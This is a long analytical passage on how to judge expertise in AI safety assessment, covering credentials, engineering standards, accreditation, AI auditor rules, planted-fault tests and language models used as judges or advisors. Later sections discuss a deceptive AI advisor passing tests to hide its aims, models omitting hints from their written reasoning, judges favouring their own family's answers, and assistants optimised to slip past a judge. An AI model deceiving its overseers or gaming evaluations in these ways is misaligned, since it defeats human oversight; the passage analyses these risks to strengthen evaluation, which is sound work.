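Goldman treats a credential as an appraisal by other experts. He assumes that the authorities in a field certify trainees who have mastered what the authorities consider its fundamental methods and basic facts. A credential therefore shows that its holder agrees with the certifiers, and it is only as reliable as their knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argues that the mental health profession has many credentials but doubtful expertise. He also imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement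 adds no evidence beyond his own word. A consultant certified by a company that teaches its own way of auditing AI may be in the same position as those followers.

The board could also listen to the consultants argue. It can't judge most of their technical claims, but it can notice if one of them answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can appear better informed than she is. The board could reduce this risk by asking the consultants to argue in writing.

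Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can use it because she can easily check some claims later, even if she can't judge them when the expert makes them. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who couldn't repair an air conditioner can still tell that it works again.

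Safety assessors are harder to check in this way. If an assessor approves a system and five years pass without an accident, the same might easily have happened without her review. If she rejects a system and the owner scraps it, nobody will find out whether she was right. Goldman adds that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train, which would give a credential some support. A credential lacks that support in a field where nobody has a proven record yet.

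### What engineering standards require

The electronics standard IEC 61508 requires everyone involved in the safety work, including assessors, to be competent, and requires the organisation to document their competence. It lists factors to consider when judging competence, such as the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the design, and the person's training, experience and knowledge of the technology. It does not require an examination or a minimum number of years of experience.

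The standard is much more exact about independence. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. At level 1, someone who had no part in the design may assess it. Level 2 requires an independent person or an independent department, level 3 an independent department or an independent organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option applies if the design is complex or new, or the developers have little experience of similar designs. A large company may be able to use a separate part of itself as the independent organisation if that part has its own management and resources.

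The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has a similar scale for confirmation reviews, in which someone checks whether a key document, such as the safety case, meets the standard. I0 only recommends the review, but if it takes place, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. I1 requires the review, with the same condition. At I2 the reviewer must also be outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The required level generally rises with the danger, and a safety case for the most hazardous functions needs I3. The analysis that determines how hazardous a function is always needs I3. This exception is sensible because a department that reviewed its own analysis could lower the rating and so qualify for easier reviews of everything else.

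Both standards define levels of independence that a reader can check against an organisation chart, but neither has a comparable scale for competence. This is understandable because it is easier to find out who an assessor reports to than whether she would recognise a misleading test result. Without such a scale, however, a safety case can meet all the independence rules and still contain very little evidence of the assessor's skill.

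### Who vouches for the assessor

Other bodies can vouch for assessors and for the firms that employ them. A certifier states that a person, product or organisation meets a standard, while an accreditation body checks whether the certifier is competent to say so. Most countries have one main accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. The relevant standards divide the work as follows:

| Body | What it judges | Standard the body must meet |
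|---|---|---|
| Certifier of persons | One person's competence, such as an auditor's | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Inspection body | A particular item or design, such as a boiler | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certifier of management systems | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certifier of products | Products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Accreditation body | All the bodies above | ISO/IEC 17011 |

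Assessing a safety case is closest to inspection, because an inspector may use professional judgment to decide whether a particular item meets a general requirement. The EU's railway rules, for example, require the bodies that independently assess risky changes to meet ISO/IEC 17020. That standard covers a body's competence, impartiality and consistency, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, which announces new editions of 17020 and 17024 in spring 2026. ISO/IEC 17024 applies to the certification of individuals rather than firms, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (2026) describes as based on a structured assessment of the person, repeated at intervals.

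Suppose the supplier of the hospital's language model holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. The hospital would then be relying on a ladder of vouching:

1. The supplier states that it manages its AI work properly.
2. An audit team examines the supplier's management and reports that it does.
3. A certifier vouches for the audit team and issues the certificate.
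4. An accreditation body vouches for the certifier.
5. Accreditation bodies from other countries vouch for the accreditation body, which in turn helps to vouch for them.

At the fifth and highest level, accreditors assess one another. Their worldwide association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, also sets timetables for them. For example, IAS (2026) follows its 36-month timetable for moving certifiers of persons to the new edition of 17024. A government may back its national accreditor, but ministers are seldom better than accreditors at judging audits.

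Accreditors at the top of the chain assess one another, but this isn't a fatal flaw, since those from different countries have some reason to expose each other's failings. What each body examines matters more. By Hardwig's rule, a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and here only the audit team has seen anything of the supplier. The bodies above it provide evidence about the auditors, mostly about their procedures and records, although accreditors also watch some audits. An accreditor watching an audit can see whether the team asked sensible questions, but it usually can't see what the team missed because it doesn't know what there was to find.

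### Rules for people who assess AI

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 only in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor of certifiers, quotes many of its clauses. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, the principles of auditing, and how a client monitors and measures its own AI management. Members of the audit team may divide the required knowledge of the technical activity under audit between them, since one person may not have all the skills. For the hospital's supplier, the team would need to understand both language models and healthcare. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

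The certifier has to define how much knowledge is enough to meet these requirements. It also evaluates and monitors its own auditors, though it must demonstrate that its evaluation methods work. This leaves the certifier considerable discretion. For example, a similar standard for information security requires auditors to have "sufficient" workplace experience, where the previous version required four years. Someone then asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, whether six months or a year would be enough.

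In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and that twelve more had applied. It was assessing them partly by watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. The certificates they issue concern an organisation's policies and processes, so a supplier could deserve one and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice about kidney patients. ISO says that the audit can form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products. Such a scheme would be more useful to the hospital.

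The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems: certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. The government chose to begin with individuals. It planned a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and a skills framework, and only later work on a certificate or register, perhaps starting with auditors. The roadmap does not itself assess anyone's training, experience or performance. By June 2026 the consortium existed, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, was leading its work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS has an interest in the outcome because it offers qualifications and had earlier called for a register of AI assurance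 professionals.

Individuals can already get certificates elsewhere. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification scheme*, for instance, describes a "Lead Auditor" credential that PECB awards under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of the certificates on offer in 2025, and said that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to enrol with the state. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that he signed two bills on audits and independent assessments of AI, the first such standards in any American state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state statutes.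 A machine-written summary from March 2026, AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, adds that auditors must follow industry standards, avoid conflicts of interest and keep information confidential, and that a state agency handles reports of misconduct. These rules mainly concern conduct. The duty to follow industry standards could become a test of skill, but only once the industry has demanding enough standards.

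The EU's voluntary code of practice, in use since August 2025, asks for outside evaluators with significant expertise in the relevant risk and with skill and experience in evaluating models. Its examples of suitable qualifications for a developer's own evaluation teams include a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work, and having designed an evaluation method that other people use. The last is the closest to a check on performance, although someone who can design a good test may still be poor at finding flaws in another person's argument. The developer initially decides who qualifies.

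### Whether status predicts accuracy

Most of these rules assume that training and experience make a person's judgments more accurate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested a similar assumption in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal disease control, and ranged from relative beginners to people with 50 years of experience or more than 200 publications. After each participant briefly described their background, everyone privately rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's subject.

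The participants answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew, for example from unpublished experiments. They then saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again in private. The researchers measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth.

Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and their colleagues' average ratings of them was 0.85, even though some participants had known each other for only a minute or so. Ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 across the workshops. But ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

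Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them. The evidence for this is good, but status is a slightly better guide to accuracy than the results first suggest. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a moderate correlation would often fail to reach significance, and a score based on five questions depends a good deal on luck. Averaged across the six workshops and weighted by size, the correlation between status and accuracy is about 0.18 in each round. Status therefore has some value as a guide, but it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The organisers also invited only people with relevant training or experience, so the study can't show that a random member of the public would have done as well.

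A later study of the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had a similar result. Among 76 participants, neither title, age nor type of employer clearly affected performance. The 54 who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper were better calibrated than the rest, but the researchers compared many characteristics, so this difference may be due to chance.

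Experience may help in ways that a count of right answers doesn't capture. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people judged whether pairs of bumblebee pictures showed the same species. More experienced people gave fewer wrong answers, and perhaps fewer right ones, because they answered "don't know" much more often. The sample was small, and the researchers draw this conclusion tentatively. But a safety assessor who recognises that she can't tell is more useful than one who guesses, if the hospital lets her say so.

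Estimating a quantity is also a different task from reviewing a safety case. Experience did seem to help the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, but that evidence comes from one team of six judging its own performance.

A more direct check would be to give the same safety case to two assessors who don't confer. Comparing the faults they list would be more informative than comparing their verdicts. If each approves nine cases in ten, their verdicts will match 82 per cent of the time even if both choose at random (0.9² + 0.1²). If one finds six serious faults and the other finds six different ones, the hospital knows that each missed at least half of the serious faults.

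### The case for waiting

A field with no settled methods has good reasons to delay credentials. The UK government thinks setting up a regulated professional body for AI assurance now may be premature. It also warns that certifying particular methods could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to improve those methods. Goldman's account of credentials also implies that if certifiers don't yet know what works, a certificate shows only that its holder has learned their opinions. A syllabus written in early 2026 would have done little to prepare an assessor for the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July.

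Without credentials, anyone can claim to be an assessor or auditor. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and said that the quality of what they sell is unclear. It cited a report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm. Firms mostly train their own auditors, so even honest auditors may have learned quite different things. A hospital that can't tell good firms from bad ones will probably choose on price, which favours less careful firms because careful assessment costs more.

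The argument for waiting is convincing for certificates of skill but weak for rules of conduct. Even before anyone agrees on the best way to test a model, a register can require assessors to disclose their interests, methods and past assessments, and can remove those who invent results. For this reason, Britain's decision to begin with a code of ethics and California's to begin with enrolment both seem right. But buyers may take "enrolled" to mean "competent", much as builders read more into the Grenfell cladding certificate than its issuer had checked. A register that doesn't test skill should therefore state this prominently.

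### Tests with planted faults

An assessor can be tested even in an immature field, as long as somebody knows the right answers. Laboratories already take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. An organiser could test safety assessors similarly by planting faults in a safety case that several reviewers consider sound. Faults suggested by the hospital's documents include a test report on an earlier version of the model, an average that hides the results for kidney patients, and a cited paper that supports only a weaker claim than the one in the text.

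The organiser plants faults in a safety case, records them, and gives the altered case to each assessor. Even a novice can then compare the assessor's list of faults with the organiser's. This solves most of the problem with track records, because an assessor's findings can be checked within weeks instead of after an accident that may never happen. The organiser still has to be an expert, since planting a realistic fault takes skill. But other people can inspect the planted faults and object if they are too easy or aren't really faults, which is simpler than judging an assessor's whole career.

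The test also has to count false alarms, or an assessor who objected to every page would get full marks. It should include sections without planted faults and let assessors mark a point as "can't tell from these documents". Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of an assessor's detection rate. If she finds 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her detection rate is about 44 to 97 per cent. If she finds 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to 66 to 90 per cent. Fifty faults would be too many for one safety case, so a good test would need to cover several cases.

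Planted faults can also show how thorough a real assessment was, a technique software testers call error seeding. Suppose the hospital plants 10 faults in its own safety case before the assessor reads it, and she finds 8 of them along with 12 genuine faults. If she finds genuine faults at the same rate, there were about 15 genuine faults in all (12 / 0.8), so about 3 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because genuine faults that survived the hospital's own checks are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. The hospital must then remove every planted fault, and someone other than the person who planted them should confirm that they are gone.

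Burgman and colleagues argue that the people who need accurate judgments have the right and the responsibility to set such tests, and that the questions should resemble those experts will face in the real task. They also ask whether experts would agree to be tested. Only one of the 124 people who attended their workshops refused to let the researchers use his or her estimates. Consultants with a business to protect may be less willing, so a regulator or a group of hospitals would probably have to make the test a condition of work.

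A proficiency test measures what an assessor can do when she is trying. Many of the Gujarat auditors who passed polluting plants could presumably have read their instruments correctly. The test also covers only the kinds of fault its organiser thought of, and loses its value once the answers circulate. Even so, the hospital's board would learn more from giving both consultants the same altered safety case and a week to review it than from comparing their certificates.

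## Judgments made by AI models

The hospital's fourth item of evidence is a table of scores that a second language model gave to the assistant's answers. The second model is acting as a model judge, an AI model whose verdicts on outputs, systems or arguments people use as evidence. Model judges are attractive because they can mark 10,000 answers in the time a pharmacist takes to mark a few dozen. Models also rate how much of a developer's research AI now does, and researchers have tried them as reviewers of safety cases. Some people have proposed taking a model's advice on whether another AI system is safe. These verdicts differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them. A pharmacist can check a verdict on a dose in a minute by looking it up, which nobody can do for a verdict on whether a new system will cause a disaster.

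### Instrument reading or expert testimony

The hospital should ask for the kind of calibration record it keeps for a blood-glucose meter if the scores are instrument readings, or ask Walton's six questions if they are expert testimony.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a person who tells you something offers you an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. On this view a language model can't testify, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it says. Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), puts more weight on whether the statement is reliable. She imagines a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils still learn about it. If a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it, a machine's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent it from doing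 the same.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggest a middle term, "quasi-testimony", in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). They wrote that a machine's assertions, unlike a person's, follow a script and stay within the context its programmers had in mind, which is true of a station announcement but no longer true of machines in general, now that there are language models. They also wrote that machines make different mistakes from people, and that a small change in the input can cause a large error. This difference still matters for safety, because the signs that help us judge a human expert, such as hesitation over a hard case, may mislead us about a model.

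Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, take a harsher view in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They regard language models as producers of "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for the truth. This lack of regard for the truth removes one reason we have for believing people, that they are trying to be right, but it doesn't show that a model's verdicts are wrong. We trust a thermometer, which isn't trying to be right either, because somebody compared it with known temperatures. Graydon and Lehman also expect models to repeat patterns from their training data and to struggle with unusual cases. This is a better argument because the hospital can test it.

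People validate instruments by testing them on samples, and they question witnesses. Both methods work to some extent on a model judge. The hospital can test the model every month on 1,000 answers that pharmacists have already marked, which no human expert would agree to. It can also ask the model why it passed a particular dose, but the reply is new text that may have little to do with what produced the verdict.

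Validation results also generalize less well to untested cases for the judge than for a thermometer. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 40 degrees will almost certainly be right at 30, because the liquid in it expands smoothly, but a judge that is right about antibiotics and painkillers may still be wrong about insulin. The hospital should therefore validate the judge like an instrument, and treat any verdict outside the validated range as the opinion of an expert whose record nobody has checked.

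### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American courts face the same choice. When a human expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires her to show that the tool is reliable. A party can avoid this requirement by offering the output alone, or through a technician who only ran the tool. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin (reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

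The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the version published in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The American Association for Justice objected that it might still cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording seems better because a camera can be complicated without producing any conclusions.

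The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new text, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft note lists questions that a safety assessor could use unchanged: has anyone validated the system in circumstances sufficiently like the case at hand, do its training data represent the people concerned, can others reproduce the output, and have bodies independent of the developer evaluated it?

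Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would extend hearsay to cover AI statements, so a witness generally couldn't repeat a chatbot's output unless an exception applied. His proposal works well for the police officer, but it seems less useful for safety cases, where the reader mostly wants to know how often the AI judge is wrong.

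Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to send the redraft out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Members of expert panels that spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

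### The critical questions for a model judge

Walton wrote his questions for human experts, but each has a counterpart for a model:

| Walton's question | For a model judge | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How accurate is it on this task? | Compare its verdicts with pharmacists' verdicts on the same answers |
| Field | Does the validation set match the use? | Validate on the assistant's own answers, with the final instructions |
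| Opinion | What does the verdict literally say? | Print the judge's instructions and scale next to the scores |
| Trustworthiness | Does it favour its own or related models' answers? | Mix in answers written by other models and by people |
| Consistency | Do unrelated judges agree? | Have another developer's model mark a sample |
| Backup evidence | Did its stated reasons drive the verdict? | Change a detail that shouldn't matter and run it again |

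The most relevant published result on accuracy is probably from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations in which GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets criteria that doctors wrote. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure of agreement with doctors' own decisions, and it beat the average doctor in five of seven subject areas. These results are respectable, but they also show that doctors often disagree about such criteria. The hospital also cannot work out from a single agreement figure how many dangerous doses the judge misses. If 3 per cent of answers are dangerous, a judge that passed everything would be right 97 per cent of the time.

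An AI judge needs to be validated with the same instructions it will be given in use. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security. GPT-4.1 gave the structure of the arguments an average rating of 2.7 when it had only a description of what to check, and 3.45 for the same arguments when it had step-by-step instructions. If a hospital validates a judge and then improves the wording of its instructions, the earlier validation doesn't cover the new version, even though the model is the same.

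On the scale that Yu and colleagues used, 1 means a perfect case and 5 a totally flawed one, so the second of those two ratings is the worse one. The hospital's scores are ambiguous, because "safe" might mean that the dose was right, that it was wrong but harmless, or only that the judge noticed no error. Goal G5 in the hospital's diagram does not specify which meaning applies.

AI models can favour their own answers when they act as judges. A model might also score its own answers highly because they are good, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used human experts' ratings to allow for real differences in quality. It compared nine model judges on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave systematically higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. If the hospital's assistant and its judge come from the same supplier,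 the scores are probably too high. The Hugging Face investigators' AI assistants, which tended to side with the agents they were studying, may have had a related problem.

Using unrelated judges should help, but they may disagree. Yu and colleagues measured agreement between their four models with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across twelve combinations of criterion and instructions, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine. Kappa somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because it treats ratings of 3 and 4 as being as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5, and most of the average ratings were close to 3. Even so, the models showed little sign of recognising the same differences in quality.

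When judges do agree, they may share a mistake. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time on a question with four options. A second judge therefore adds less evidence than the hospital might hope, and the next section shows how to allow for this.

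An AI judge's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. If the file contains a note that a consultant approved the dose, the judge might pass the dose because of the note but give body weight as its reason. Deleting the note and running the judge again would be a better test than reading its explanation.

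### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the second model flags 4 per cent of the assistant's answers as dangerous. This is not yet an estimate of how many are dangerous, because the judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The flags consist of the dangerous answers it catches and the safe answers it wrongly flags:

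flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is 2.9 per cent if the sensitivity is 0.7, and 4.2 per cent if it is 0.5. In 10,000 answers, the counts would be roughly these:

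| | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 294 | 417 |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 206 | 208 |
| Dangerous answers missed | 88 | 208 |
| Safe answers flagged | 194 | 192 |
| Total flagged | 400 | 400 |

The hospital sees only the bottom row. In both columns, nearly half the flags are false alarms, but one column has more than twice as many missed answers as the other.

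The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's two error rates. Suppose the pharmacists gave the judge 500 safe answers and it wrongly flagged 10. Its measured specificity is 0.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.964 to 0.989. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the true rate could then be from about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. The problem is worse for rare faults. If only 2 answers in 10,000 are dangerous, this judge will flag about 200 safe ones, and no plausible validation set could measure its specificity precisely enough to estimate so low a rate. The formula can even give a negative rate. If the judge flags 1.5 per cent of answers, the result is −0.7 per cent, which may be due to chance in the sample or may mean that the specificity measured earlier no longer holds.

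That second possibility is the more serious weakness, because the formula assumes that the judge's error rates in use are the same as in validation. For example, the supplier might update the assistant so that it explains its doses more fluently. Suppose the true rate of dangerous answers rises from 2.9 to 4 per cent, but the more persuasive explanations reduce the judge's sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.35. The judge now flags 3.3 per cent of answers, and the formula, with the old sensitivity, gives a true rate of 1.9 per cent. Both the raw and corrected figures have improved even though the assistant has become more dangerous.

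Selection can cause the same shift without any update. If the supplier tries twenty versions of the assistant and keeps the one the judge likes best, that version may have won partly because the judge can't see the faults in some of its answers. Training the assistant on the judge's scores makes this even more likely.

Pharmacists can fix this by marking a fresh random sample of current answers, including ones the judge passed. In the first column of the table, 100 flagged answers would contain about 51 dangerous ones, and 300 passed answers about 3. Weighting these shares by the size of each group gives the true rate of 2.9 per cent without relying on old error rates. The estimate would be rough because it depends heavily on the 3 or so dangerous answers found among those passed. But it would rest on the pharmacists' judgments, with the model used only to sort answers into the two groups.

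### Models that review safety cases

Pharmacists can agree on most doses, so a judge of dosing answers has something close to an answer key, but a reviewer of safety cases seldom does. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using language models on assurance arguments, mostly to write parts of them or to suggest defeaters. Eight of the 14 works described a study of how well the models did.

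In four works, researchers tested the models on notation, for instance on whether one element can have several others beneath it. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in manuals on the internet, so a good score may show only that the model was trained on them. In six, researchers compared a model's output with something people had written. In one of these, they reported that a model looking for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider completely identified more than half of them. But the human-written material came from papers published before the models finished training, so the models might have been repeating text they were trained on. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what aircraft certification requires.

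They also ask what the model is supposed to be better than, since a person with a checklist of common defeaters might do as well at less risk. Supervising a model is also a different job from reading the case oneself, and nobody has measured how well anyone does it. They conclude that studies had not yet shown that the tools work and that the tools were still experimental, which is a fair reading of the evidence in May 2025. That evidence doesn't show that models can't do the work, and the worry about memorised examples would disappear if a model found real faults in an unpublished case.

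Later that year, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for part of a self-driving system. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, under three sets of instructions, five times each, for a total of 960 reviews. There was no answer key, so one of the researchers rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, after agreeing guidelines with a senior colleague. On a scale where 1 is best, the averages ran from 1.95 for DeepSeek-R1 with detailed steps and a worked example to 3.59 for GPT-4o with neither.

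For some faults, the correct answer was known. The pump's safety case used five labels more than once. GPT-4.1 found all five in one of its reviews, but the models in general reliably found only about half of such duplicates. Gemini reported that two goals, both labelled G3, had no support, when one of them had plenty. All the models sometimes missed goals that the author had explicitly marked as unfinished. They also criticised cases for citing outside documents that the researchers hadn't given them, a false alarm that a human reviewer could clear up with one email.

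Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. The four models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study's design is a more lasting problem, because it included no human reviews for comparison and didn't count the serious faults the models missed. Its results therefore can't settle Graydon and Lehman's question. Researchers could plant faults in a safety case, as one might to test a human assessor, and then compare how many are missed by a model, a person with a checklist, and a person working with the model.

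### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic uses its own models to do the grading for its R&D Automation Index, which put 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work at level AL4 (mostly done by Claude) in August 2026. Whether these grades can be trusted is open to question, because Claude was assessing Claude's own contribution.

Suppose each grade is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the work reached AL4, and all the pieces of work count equally. In February the rater graded less than 1 per cent of the work as reaching AL4, so it can't have wrongly passed much more than 1 per cent of the lower-level work. If it made errors at the same rate in August, false passes explain only about 1 point of the 26, so a constant bias in Claude's favour can't account for the rise. If the rater also recognised only 70 per cent of the work that did reach AL4 (a sensitivity of 0.7), the correction formula would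 put the true share at about 36 per cent.

A change in the rater's bias could explain the difference between the two months. If by August the rater was wrongly grading 20 per cent of lower-level work as higher-level, the true share would be only about 7.5 per cent, even if it caught all the higher-level work. This might happen if Anthropic had moved to a newer model as rater, or if Claude had begun writing more of the records that the rater read. Engineers could test for it by regrading a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from. An outside evaluator with access to the records would be better still, since a high figure may impress investors but alarm regulators, giving Anthropic reasons to favour either a higher or a lower one.

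Until somebody does this, the index is decent evidence that Claude's share of the work grew a great deal, but it only weakly supports the figure of 26 per cent. It would be even weaker evidence that a model is below some danger threshold, because the serious error would then be missing an AL4 task, and the February reading doesn't show how many of those the rater misses.

### Deference to AI advisors

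*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early attempt to sort the arguments that AI developers might make, describes four. A developer could argue that its systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the systems are trustworthy although they could cause one. The fourth argument, intended for when AI is much more powerful, is that credible AI advisors judge the systems to be safe, so people should defer to them.

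A safety case that relies on an AI model's judgment uses Walton's argument from expert opinion, with the model as the expert. The reason for doing this is that human review gets weaker as systems become harder to understand. If a model could read every line of another system's training records and predict its behaviour better than any engineer, an assessor who overruled the model would usually make things worse. Goldman's novice is in the same position with a human expert and should sometimes defer.

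To show that an AI advisor is credible, the developer must show that it is honest, which requires an argument of the third kind, about the trustworthiness of an AI system. Deference therefore requires the developer to justify trust in the advisor instead of the system under review. This might still be worth doing if the advisor were easier to vouch for, perhaps because it was older, less capable or more thoroughly tested. One well-tested advisor could also review many systems.

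Testing helps less with an AI advisor than it does with doses. People can test an advisor on questions whose answers they know, such as which of ten models someone has deliberately sabotaged, and a good result would be evidence of skill. But an advisor that meant to deceive them about one important system would have a strong reason to answer all the test questions correctly, so a thousand right answers would be about as likely from a dishonest advisor as from an honest one. An honest advisor could also fail if its developer had trained it on much the same data as the system under review and it had the same blind spots.

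Clymer and colleagues were writing about the future, and practice has since moved somewhat closer to what they described. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had a model do most of their reading. They took responsibility for the conclusions, so they did not fully defer to the model.

Their example suggests how a developer could use an advisor long before anyone can show that it is credible. If the advisor objects that a safety case cites a test of the wrong version, an engineer can check the objection against the test report. She has no specific claim to check when the advisor reports no problems, so she must either trust it or look for problems herself.

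## How much confidence testimony adds to a claim

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly testimony of any kind supports a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however expert its source. For example, when an AI advisor answers every test question correctly, its developer learns very little about whether it is deceptive if a deceptive advisor would have done the same.

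### Single, repeated and relayed reports

Suppose an evaluator says "safe" with probability 0.9 if the hospital's dose assistant is safe, and with probability 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of her report is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for using it:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If the hospital thought the assistant was as likely to be safe as not, the report raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent confidence. If the hospital had started at 10 per cent, the same report would raise its confidence only to 25 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that final confidence may be high only because people were confident before they saw the evidence. A safety case should therefore give the starting figure as well as the final one.

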